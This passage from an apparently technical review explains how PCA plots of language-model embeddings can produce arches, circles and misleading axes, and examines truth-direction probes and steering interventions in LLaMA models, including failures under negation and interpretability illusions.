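Both make sense geometrically. If PCA keeps little of a sentence's vector, the sentence's new position depends on a small and perhaps unrepresentative part of that vector. If the eleventh neighbour is almost as similar to the sentence as the tenth, a slight change can swap them.

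Retained energy and contrast each still predicted recall after Loganathan and colleagues controlled for the other and for several more properties, such as word frequency. These partial correlations were modest. With PCA, they ranged from 0.11 to 0.25 for retained energy and from 0.24 to 0.38 for contrast across the four sentence models. Density, the average similarity to the ten nearest neighbours, had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.49 with recall in MiniLM, GTE and MPNet when the researchers controlled only for word frequency. It added almost nothing once they included retained energy and contrast.

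Some of the effect isn't specific to PCA. In MiniLM, sentences in dense regions also kept more neighbours when Loganathan and colleagues added random noise to the vectors instead of applying PCA, though the correlation was weaker (0.28 against 0.42). The result also depends on the measure. The correlation with density fell to 0.19 when they scored changes in rank instead of recall, and disappeared when they scored how well distances were preserved.

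Loganathan and colleagues also used search to test whether lost neighbours matter in practice. On SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific documents with 300 queries, shortening MiniLM's vectors to 32 dimensions lowered a standard score for the quality of the top ten results by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Queries in dense regions lost less, with a correlation of 0.25. They found no such relation on a second collection, NFCorpus, but the reason is unclear because they used a different embedding model there and the queries varied less in density.

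For a PCA plot of sentences, an author can calculate each point's retained energy by dividing the squared length of its centred position on the plot by the squared length of its full centred vector. If one sentence retains 60% and another 2%, the second point's position shows very little about its sentence. Drawing points with low retained energy fainter would warn readers and show whether the problem affects one colour more than the other. This might happen if the unfair sentences in a corpus are more varied than the fair ones and differ mostly in directions that the plot leaves out.

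## Arches and circles in PCA plots of ordered concepts

When researchers plot sentences with PCA and colour them by a smoothly varying score, such as a rating from very unfair to very fair, the points often form an arch with the colours in order along it. PCA produces an arch for many sets of items that change gradually from one end of an order to the other, including sets with no meaning. Readers may therefore mistake the arch for a discovery about how the model represents fairness, and look for a meaning in the vertical axis.

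### From an order to an arch

Suppose five sentences range from very unfair to very fair, and each adds one new feature that the later sentences keep. The table shows their embeddings, with one coordinate per feature. The last three columns list an angle θ for each sentence, spaced in equal steps, and two cosines.

| Sentence | Embedding | θ | cos θ | cos 2θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very unfair) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 18° | 0.95 | 0.81 |
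| 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 54° | 0.59 | −0.31 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 90° | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 126° | −0.59 | −0.31 |
| 5 (very fair) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 162° | −0.95 | 0.81 |

PCA places these five vectors at 1.02 cos θ on the first component and 0.54 cos 2θ on the second. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the points lie on the parabola y = 2x² − 1 after rescaling each axis. PCA can flip either axis, so the arch may open upwards or downwards.

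The points can't lie on a straight line because the distances between them grow too slowly. Neighbouring sentences are 1 apart, so on a straight line the first and last, which are four steps apart, would be at a distance of 4. Their actual distance is only √4 = 2, so the chain has to bend. Distances between sentence embeddings often grow slowly like this, because two sentences about unrelated things are already about as far apart as sentences get.

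The cosines appear because similar items must have similar positions. The pattern that varies most slowly along the order falls steadily from one end to the other, as cos θ does. It explains the most variance, so it becomes PC1. PC2 must be uncorrelated with PC1, so it is the next slowest pattern, which falls and then rises again, as cos 2θ does. The same reasoning holds approximately for longer orders if similarity depends only on how far apart two items are and levels off with distance.

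The embeddings in the example encode only each sentence's position in the order, and PC2 is a function of that position, so the vertical axis doesn't represent a second property. An author might mistake it for one, such as "moral clarity", because the clearly fair and clearly unfair sentences are at one end and the middling ones are at the other.

A correlation wouldn't reveal this, because PC2 falls and rises symmetrically, which makes its correlation with the order exactly 0. In Schramowski and colleagues' study of BERT, the second component had a near-zero correlation with human ratings, which could mean that it is unrelated to approval or that it forms an arch. A scatter plot of the component against the ratings would distinguish these cases.

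### From a cycle to a circle

Months and seasons form cycles, so they have no ends. Suppose the embeddings of the four seasons have length 1, neighbouring seasons have a cosine of 0.5, and opposite seasons have a cosine of 0. PCA then places spring at (0.71, 0), summer at (0, 0.71), autumn at (−0.71, 0) and winter at (0, −0.71). These points lie on a circle, and each of the two components accounts for half the variance.

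In a cycle, the slowest wave has to return to its starting value, so it completes a full turn, whereas cos θ in the arch covers only half a turn. The wave can also start anywhere in the cycle, and two versions a quarter turn apart, cos φ and sin φ, have the same variance. Plotted against each other, they form the circle x² + y² = 1. PCA may return this circle at any rotation, so it doesn't matter which season is at the top.

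An arch whose ends curl inwards can look like a circle with a gap. The two can be told apart by measuring the similarity between the first and last items in the full embeddings. In a cycle, these items are about as similar as any other neighbours, while in an open order they are among the least similar pairs.

### Horseshoes in ecology, politics and genetics

Statisticians knew about these curves long before language models. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) includes examples from archaeology, where David Kendall came across horseshoes in 1970 while ordering finds by age, and from psychology, where they are called the Guttman effect. In a survey of Belgium in squares 10 km wide, ecologists found a strong horseshoe that closely followed altitude. Ecologists see this pattern so often that they have standard methods for removing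 it.

*Applications and Comparison of Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Microbiome Data* (Armstrong, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) includes a plot that closely resembles a coloured map of sentences. Each point is a soil sample, described by the microbes in it and coloured by its acidity, and the samples form a horseshoe. Acidity was measured separately, so the smooth change in colour along the curve is good evidence that the microbes vary with acidity, but the bend adds nothing to that evidence.

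Diaconis and colleagues worked out the mathematics for votes in the US House of Representatives. They took the 401 members who had voted on at least 90% of 669 roll calls in 2005 and measured the distance between two members by how often they disagreed. Multidimensional scaling to three dimensions, adjusted to give less weight to large distances, produced two horseshoes, one for each party.

Their model of voting explains the curves. Each member has a place on a line from left to right, and each bill splits the line at a random point, so that members on one side vote yes and the rest vote no. The number of bills that separate two members is proportional to the distance between them on the line. If the votes are coordinates, the squared distance between two voting records is therefore proportional to the gap in the order, as with the five sentences.

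Diaconis and colleagues also correct the claim that such curves are always parabolas. With their adjustment, the two components for a single group are close to sin(3.67t) and cos(6.39t), where t runs from −0.5 to 0.5. The first component peaks at t = 0.43 and then falls, so the ends of the curve turn inwards. The most extreme member has the same position on the first axis as the member 14% of the way in from the end. The item at the far left or right of a horseshoe may therefore not be the most extreme one.

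The order along the curves was real, and it mostly agreed with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal organisation that scores members on 20 votes a year. But two Republicans, both rated 15%, were far apart on the curve, at ranks 248 and 373. Each had taken the liberal side three times, but never on the same bill. The plot showed how similarly members voted, which is related to ideology but not the same.

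In genetics, a correct description of similarity can lead to the wrong explanation. Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, re-examine maps that Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues had made nearly thirty years earlier by colouring continents according to the principal components of human gene frequencies. The maps showed gradients and regular waves that look like traces of ancient migrations, but waves can arise simply because a population usually resembles its neighbours more than distant populations. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, write that these periodic shapes can be confused with the signs of specific migrations, and propose a version of PCA that models and corrects for the similarity of neighbouring places.

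### Arches from random walks

Items can form an arch without having anything meaningful in common. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) applies PCA to a random walk, in which each point is the previous point plus a random step. In a space with many more dimensions than there are steps, random steps are almost perpendicular. The walk is therefore a longer version of the five sentences, where each step also added something at right angles to everything before it.

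"PCA of High Dimensional Random Walks with Comparison to Neural Network Training" proves that a random walk's position on component k after t of n steps is proportional to cos(πkt/n). In a long walk, component k explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. The first twelve components explain about 95%, even though the walk uses thousands of dimensions. A simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves.

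If an author coloured the points of this walk by step number, the plot would show a smooth arch with 76% of the variance on its axes. Both features normally count in a plot's favour, but they do not show that the vectors mean anything.

Good predictions from a linear probe would not show it either. Predicting the step number from PC1 alone accounts for 96/π⁴, or 98.6%, of its variance, because cos θ falls almost in a straight line over most of its range. The probe would predict held-out steps from the same walk about as well, since each lies close to training steps. Leaving out a long stretch of the order is a harder test.

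An arch in ordered data is evidence that the vectors change gradually. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied walks that are pulled back towards the starting point. With a strong enough pull, each point becomes independent of the last, the variance spreads almost evenly over the components, and the arch disappears. To show more than gradual change, an author has to compare the plot with a random walk. A comparison with shuffled vectors can't show this, because shuffling removes the gradual change and therefore the arch.

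Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied plots of neural network training, where each point is the full set of a network's weights at one moment. Researchers had noticed that two components explain most of the variance in such plots. For the image classifier ResNet-50, the variances resembled those of a random walk with drift (a constant push in one direction).

### False oscillations

A related problem occurs in neuroscience, where Shinn (2023) showed in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* that PCA can return oscillating components for signals that do not oscillate. Dyer and Kording's (2023) commentary, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, explains that this happens when signals change smoothly over time or space, or when the same brief signal occurs slightly earlier in some recordings than in others. Nearly everything scientists record changes smoothly, so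 the same waves can appear in very different data.

A small example in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) shows how shifts in time do this. Every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but neuron i has its own strength aᵢ and a small shift τᵢ. Its response is

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t),

where z′ is the rate at which z changes. One component can follow z and another z′, which is positive while the signal rises and negative while it falls. The second component looks like an oscillation, though each neuron's activity only rises and falls once.

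Plotting z′ against z gives a closed loop, because both are near zero before and after the response. If the points are coloured by time, the colours run around the loop in order, much like months around a circle. So a loop does not prove that the concept is cyclic.

### Places, dates and months in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language models represent space and time*, trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of historical events, from a language model's hidden vectors for their names. The predictions for places form a recognisable map of the world. The probe learned the map's axes from real coordinates, so the evidence is the probe's accuracy on names it was not trained on.

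Such a map shows that location can be recovered from the vectors, at least approximately. But a linear probe can read a position from any vectors that change gradually with it, as the random walk showed. If the model gives similar vectors to places that people write about in similar contexts, and those places tend to be near each other, a probe can succeed even if the model never uses coordinates.

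*Not all language model features are one-dimensionally linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) reports circles for days of the week and months of the year. As with the seasons, a circle follows if the similarity between two days depends only on how far apart they are in the weekly cycle. The circle shows that Sunday is next to Monday in the model's vectors, as it is in the calendar, but not that the model uses the circle to count days.

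Similar shapes appear in the vectors that encode a token's position. GPT-2 learns one vector for each position and adds it to the token's vector. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) reports that these position vectors form a helix in a high-dimensional space. A helix combines a circle with steady movement along a third axis, so it needs two waves of the same frequency and one component that changes more slowly. All three components can arise when the similarity between vectors depends mainly on the distance between their positions.

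GPT-2 certainly uses these vectors, because they are how its designers gave it information about word order. But a helix in a plot does not show that any later layer works by moving along that helix. Ning and colleagues also run PCA without centring, so the average vector may account for part of what their axes show.

### The same shapes from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to how often words occur near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j appear together within a short stretch of text, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their separate probabilities. The quantity

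Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 0.67 if they do so twice as often. Word-embedding methods such as word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate M.

In Wikipedia, M depends mostly on the gap between two months or two years, so the dot products of their vectors do too. This produces a circle for months and an open curve for years in the PCA plot. Karkada and colleagues find that M falls off roughly as exp(−Δ/σ), where Δ is the gap and σ sets how quickly M falls. A wave of frequency k then has variance proportional to 1/(1 + σ²k²).

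If σ is large, the variance falls off as 1/k², and the curve for years has the same shape and shares of variance as a random walk. Nearby years have similar vectors because writers mention them together, while nearby points of a random walk are similar because they share most of their steps. A reader can't tell from a PCA plot which of these causes produced the curve.

The predicted curves match word vectors from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, and they also resemble the hidden vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a small text generator from Google. The exceptions have ordinary explanations:

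- "May" is out of place among the word vectors because it is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the axes. In Gemma, the context removes the ambiguity.
- The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has a great many articles.
- Gemma reads years digit by digit, so it gives similar vectors to years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835.

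For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading components vary gradually across the map, as they do in the maps of human genes. In Gemma, however, Karkada and colleagues dropped the first component because it tracked whether a state's name has two tokens, like "New York". An author who expected geography and coloured a map by that component might have looked for a geographic reason why New York and North Dakota have similar values.

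They also tested whether months form a circle only because writers mention them together. They set M to 0 for every pair of months, as if months occurred together no more often than chance predicts, and recalculated the word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other seasonal words keep the months in order. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

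In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the argument to other kinds of symmetry. For example, they use the same sort of word statistics to derive the spherical arrangement of stars and other celestial objects that earlier work had found in language models.

The theory is about word vectors, so its agreement with Gemma doesn't prove that Gemma's circle has the same cause. But it does show that a circle of months can form even in word vectors, which can't answer questions about the calendar. The circle correctly describes how similar the months are, but it isn't evidence of a special mechanism for reasoning about time.

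### Whether the model computes with the curve

Engels and colleagues tested this by giving models questions of the form "two days from Monday is" and replacing only the part of the hidden vector in the plane of the circle with the matching part for another day. The models' answers shifted towards the ones that fitted the new day. This shows that the models use information about the day in this plane to answer.

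A circle of days or months doesn't settle how the model adds to them. The model could move around the circle to reach the answer, or it could use the circle only to identify the starting day and find the answer another way. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the wild*, report that Llama uses base-10 addition for questions about cyclic concepts. On that account, the model would work out eight months after November as 11 + 8 = 19 and then convert 19 to July, without moving around a circle of twelve, even if its vectors for the months form one.

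Other work argues that models do compute with curves. *When models manipulate manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model places line breaks in text, which requires tracking the current line's length. The model represents this length along a curve with smaller ripples in further dimensions. Karkada and colleagues cite the study as an example of a model using such a curve in its reasoning.

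Ripples could well be useful for counting. For 100 items in order, the positions of neighbours on the first component, cos θ, differ by 0.031 in the middle but by only 0.001 at the ends. A line's first character would therefore be hard to distinguish from its second using this component alone. Higher-frequency components separate such neighbours better. Karkada and colleagues found the same benefit when they predicted years from Wikipedia word vectors, as each extra component allowed more precise predictions. The ripples in those vectors came from word counts alone, so a model can learn to use a curve that began as a by-product of the training text.

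## From a plot of true and false statements to an intervention

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) starts with PCA plots of statements coloured by whether they are true. Marks and Tegmark then tested whether a direction that separates true from false statements on one subject also does so on others, and whether shifting a model's hidden vectors along that direction changes its answers. Their study offers evidence on all three claims from the first section: that truth is recoverable from the vectors, that it organises them, and that the model uses it.

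### Plots of simple facts

Marks and Tegmark studied three of Meta's LLaMA-2 language models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built most of their statements from templates, so that statements within a dataset differ in little besides truth. Two datasets of 1,980 statements each compare numbers, one using "larger" ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") and the other "smaller". Two others join pairs of statements about cities, one with "and" and the other with "or". The table shows four more, with the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that the 70B model assigns to it.

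| Dataset | Example | Statements | Correlation of truth with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" | 1,496 | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | "The city of Paris is not in France" | 1,496 | −0.63 |
| Translations | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" | 354 | 0.95 |
| Negated translations | "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" | 354 | −0.89 |

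The correlations matter because these models learn by predicting the next token, so a direction that separates true city statements from false ones might only separate probable text from improbable text. In negated statements, truth and probability no longer match. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also made a control dataset of 10,000 non-factual texts, each ending in the most probable token or the 100th most probable one.

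To decide which hidden vectors to plot, they used an intervention called patching. They gave the model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, along with two labelled examples, and replaced one hidden vector at a time with its counterpart from the same prompt about Toronto. Then they measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Three groups of vectors had an effect, located over the city's name, over the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The plots use a vector from the group over the end of the statement. For the 13B model, it is the one over the full stop in layer 15.

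In the 13B and 70B models, the first two components separate true from false statements in the template datasets. This is evidence that the models' representations are organised by truth, but only for collections like these. Marks and Tegmark restricted the number comparisons to numbers between 51 and 99, because with a wider range the size of the numbers dominated the leading components. When they plotted the vector over the last word instead of the full stop, they sometimes saw clusters such as all the statements ending in "China", true or false. Their choices are sensible for studying truth, but they helped make truth the largest difference in the data, much as the seed verbs helped fix BERT's moral axis.

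Another of their plots is better evidence because they computed its axes from the city statements alone and then plotted other datasets on them. The first component still separated true statements from false ones among translations, number comparisons and two collections of varied facts from earlier studies.

### A direction from two averages

In their later experiments, Marks and Tegmark mainly used D, the average vector of the true statements minus that of the false ones. The usual alternative is logistic regression, which finds the direction that best separates true statements from false ones. They argue that this direction may differ from the one in which truth changes the vectors.

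Suppose true statements lie at (1 + t, t) and false ones at (−1 + t, t), where t is an unrelated property that varies widely, such as sentence length. The difference between the class means, D, is then (2, 0), which is exactly how a point moves when its statement changes from false to true. But the first coordinate alone classifies statements badly, because it also varies with t. The direction (1, −1) cancels t and separates the classes perfectly, so logistic regression finds it, even though truth has no effect on the second coordinate. For bell-shaped classes with the same covariance matrix Σ, Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds a direction proportional to Σ⁻¹D.

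*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four kinds of probe on true and false statements. Logistic regression and a similar linear method did best, but the difference of averages was still reasonably accurate. Any fitted direction can separate noise, so the direction has to be tested on statements that weren't used to compute it.

### Transfer to other subjects

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one or two datasets and tested them on all the others. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on the two sets of number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations as true or false, with each of three training methods. Number comparisons and translations have little in common except that both datasets contain true and false statements, so this is good evidence that something closely related to truth is recoverable and that the direction is not particular to one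 dataset.

Probes trained on the control texts also did well on the translations, where true statements are nearly always probable. On other datasets, especially those in which true statements tend to be improbable, they did worse than chance. So the truth probes must detect more than probability. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", because all the statements are simple and uncontroversial.

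Accurate transfer does not show that the vectors are organised by truth. In a study of vision models, *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen and Internò (2026) point out that any sufficiently rich set of features, even a random one, allows an accurate linear readout.

### Why negation defeats some probes

Marks and Tegmark were responding partly to a failure that Levinstein and Herrmann reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained small neural networks, called probes, to recognise true statements from hidden vectors. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters, trained them on six subjects and tested them on a seventh, scientific facts. Accuracy was between 81% and 83%, depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun",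 it fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts, along with negated statements about companies, to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%. They concluded that the probes had learned a feature that was correlated with truth in the training statements but not in general.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain such failures with two directions instead of one. They approximate a statement's hidden vector as

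h ≈ μ + τg + τpq,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is a general truth direction, while q reverses its meaning under negation.

The difference between the true and false averages is 2(g + q) for affirmative statements and 2(g − q) for negated ones. The dot product of these two differences is 4(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²), so a direction fitted to affirmative statements works on negated ones if g is longer than q. If q is longer, the direction reverses true and false for negated statements, and accuracy on them falls below chance.

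The same formula explains a pattern in Marks and Tegmark's plots. In an early layer of the 13B model, the direction that separates true from false city statements is opposite to the one for their negations. A few layers later the two directions are roughly perpendicular, and by layer 15 they align. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like close association, which links Paris with France whether or not the sentence contains "not". They suggest that a more general feature becomes prominent later.

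Bürger and colleagues estimated g and q from affirmative and negated statements on six topics in LLaMA3-8B. They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfectly reversed order. Along g, AUROC was 0.98 for affirmative and negated statements together, and it stayed close to 1 on topics left out of the fitting. Along q, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. g also worked for German sentences and for statements joined by "and" or "or", which were not in the training data.

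How much each of the two directions explains depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward the probes were nearly perfect on new city statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated ones was about 0. In layer 7, q explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and g about 10%. In layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had chosen for LLaMA3-8B, each explained about 33%. In later layers g explained more than q. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional structure as a stage in the model's processing.

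However, Levinstein and Herrmann's result can't be explained by their probing an early layer, because they used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. Their statements were messier than the templates and their probes were more flexible, and either difference could have contributed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that the model matters more than the probe, and tests this on models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. According to Poulis and colleagues, that study found strong transfer across simple logical changes but weaker transfer to general knowledge questions.

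### One direction, several meanings

The negation failure is an example of a wider problem, in which a direction has a clear meaning in one dataset and a different meaning in another. Researchers often interpret a direction by reading the sentences that lie furthest along it and looking for a common theme. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) repeatedly found directions in BERT whose themes were convincing within one corpus but disappeared in another.

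Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the first coordinate measures how much a sentence is about music, and the second measures how formal it is. In a collection of informal reviews, the first coordinate ranges from 0 to 5 and the second is always 0, so the sentences furthest along the direction, at position 3, are those most about music. In a collection of letters that never mention music, only the second coordinate varies, so the sentences furthest along the direction are the most formal ones. Looking at either collection alone would miss one of the two properties that the direction combines.

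Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT's geometry and partly to corpora that cover only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets, as Marks and Tegmark did when they projected other statements onto the axes from the city data, and as Levinstein and Herrmann did when they added "not" to statements.

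Methods that need no labels have a related weakness. Contrast-consistent search, introduced by Collin Burns and colleagues, trains a probe on pairs of statements with opposite truth values. The two probabilities in each pair should add up to 1, with one near 1 and the other near 0. Properties other than truth can also meet these conditions. For example, a probe could give 1 to affirmative statements about coastal cities and 0 to their negations, and reverse the two numbers for inland cities. Its probabilities would meet both conditions regardless of which statements were true.

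Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency test. In their experiments, unsupervised methods found the most prominent feature in the vectors, even when it was not knowledge. Marks and Tegmark's direction D avoids this objection because it uses labels, but their PCA plots are open to it because the researchers chose statements in which truth would vary most. Farquhar and colleagues also expect unsupervised methods to keep having trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

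### Shifting the hidden vectors

To test whether the model uses the direction, Marks and Tegmark changed the hidden vectors at the end of a statement to h′ = h + αu, where u is a unit vector along the probe's direction. They added the shift αu for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. Each prompt contained two translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", a third translation, and the words "This statement is:". The directions came from other datasets.

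They measured the effect by the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Suppose this difference averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the shift raises the average for false statements to 0.59. The effect is then (0.59 + 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.85. An effect of 0 means the shift changed nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones.

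| Source of the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities and negated cities | difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negated cities | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
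| Larger and smaller | difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Larger and smaller | logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Control texts | difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Control texts | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

These large effects support the claim that the models use information along these directions when they label a statement. They also show why a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model uses the probe's direction. All the truth probes classified translations about equally well with either method, but the difference of averages shifted the 13B model's answers far more.

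Part of that advantage may come from the length of the shift. Marks and Tegmark chose α so that the probe gives the average false statement, once shifted, the same score as the average true one. This requires α = u·D, which is ‖D‖ times the cosine between u and D. The shift along D therefore has the full length ‖D‖, and a shift along any other direction is shorter. In the example with t, the shift for logistic regression is (1, −1), which moves the first coordinate by 1, although truth changes it by 2. If the model uses only the first coordinate, this shift makes half the needed change. Comparing shifts of equal length would show how much of the advantage comes from the direction itself.

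Marks and Tegmark describe the direction derived from the control texts as a surprisingly good baseline, though weaker than the truth directions. But in the 70B model, its effect for turning false into true is 0.68, higher than the 0.58 from cities and the 0.66 from number comparisons. Its effect for turning true into false is much weaker, at 0.27. The control direction is probably this effective at turning false into true because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 for translations. Repeating the intervention on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would better show whether a direction represents truth or probability.

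### How an intervention can mislead

An intervention shows what a model does with the changed vector, which may be unlike any vector it normally processes. Models such as LLaMA rescale each hidden vector to a standard length before a layer processes it. If h has length 10 and a perpendicular shift has length 50, the new vector has length √2600, about 51. After rescaling, the sentence's original content is a fifth of its usual size, and the shift makes up nearly all of the vector. The model might then output "TRUE" for any input, which would reveal little about how it classifies ordinary statements.

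Marks and Tegmark set α to the gap between the true and false averages along u, which is a moderate shift. But they applied it to every hidden vector in the group at the end of the statement, which spans several layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the shifts can accumulate and move the vector much farther than the gap. Comparing the final positions along u with those of unaltered true statements would show whether this happened.

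Even a shift of the right length can miss the vectors a model normally produces if they lie on a curve. On the circle of seasons, moving spring halfway towards autumn in a straight line puts it at the centre, where there is no season. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a case in which a few straight directions are enough to read a quantity from a language model's vectors, even though the vectors lie on a strongly curved surface.

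Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, identify a less obvious problem. Changing a model's vectors within a chosen subspace can make the model behave as if a feature had changed, but through a pathway that is normally dormant.

A direction can separate true statements from false ones, and adding it can change the model's answer, even if the model doesn't use it to represent truth. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but the later layers ignore it. The second coordinate is 0 for every ordinary statement, but the later layers answer "TRUE" if something makes it positive. The direction u = (1, 1)/√2 classifies perfectly, because true statements have a position of 0.71 along it and false ones −0.71. To give a false statement the position of a true one, we add 1.41u, or (1, 1), which turns (−1, 0) into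 (0, 1), and the model answers "TRUE". The answer changes only because we made the second coordinate positive, and that coordinate is the same for true and false statements until we intervene.

The difference of averages is less prone to this illusion. In the example, D = (2, 0) because the second coordinate has the same average in both classes. Adding D gives (1, 0), and the answer correctly stays the same. Methods that search for the direction with the largest effect on the output are more prone to the illusion. Marks and Tegmark's test could still be affected, though, because a coordinate that varies with truth among city statements could be dormant among translations.

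In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend interventions on subspaces. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and argue that the illusions found in practice come from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues don't reject these interventions either, but look for the extra evidence that would make them convincing. The two sides disagree about how common illusions are and what counts as one, but the example shows that a changed answer isn't enough to establish that the model normally uses a direction. An author can split the direction into the part along which ordinary sentences vary and the remainder, then apply each separately. If only the remainder changes the answer, the model probably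 doesn't normally use the direction.

Random shifts of equal length are another useful but weak comparison. In 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden vectors, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 1/64, with any given direction. A random shift as long as D therefore moves the vector along D by only about 1.6% of the gap. If such shifts change the answers substantially, α is large enough to disrupt the model whatever the direction. If they don't, a larger effect from the truth direction is still weak evidence, because many directions unrelated to truth would also have a larger effect than a random one. Marks and Tegmark did not compare their results with random directions. Their control texts are a stricter comparison because they provide a meaningful direction that is easy to confuse with truth.

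### Harder statements and newer models

Poulis and colleagues tested four Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on tasks that need more steps. One task was to judge whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. In layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on this task, while a probe trained on the task itself reached 0.82. Similarly, probes trained on one-operation equations transferred well to simple facts, with an average AUROC of 0.96, but did worse on equations with two or three operations.

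Their plots also show that a picture can understate how well a probe separates true statements from false ones. With the probe's direction as one axis, true and false statements about five cities are almost indistinguishable by eye. Yet if the two groups are bell-shaped, an AUROC of 0.82 means their averages are 1.3 standard deviations apart, and a border halfway between them would classify 74% of the statements correctly.

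Asking the model "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the new truth direction almost perpendicular to the old one. Some of that change may come from logistic regression, which adjusts its direction to whatever else varies in the data. But the old probes also lost accuracy on the new prompts, sharply in some layers, so the vectors must have changed too. Adding the question did improve transfer from one-step arithmetic to simple facts, raising the AUROC to 1.0.

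Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' answers, so the counting results don't show whether the models could count. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) recommends first checking that a model can do a task, because if it can't, its vectors may look as if they represent the property in some complicated way. The drop in accuracy may also be due to statement length, since longer lists make longer statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, question the setup itself and replace the usual true-or-false probe with one that has more than two classes.

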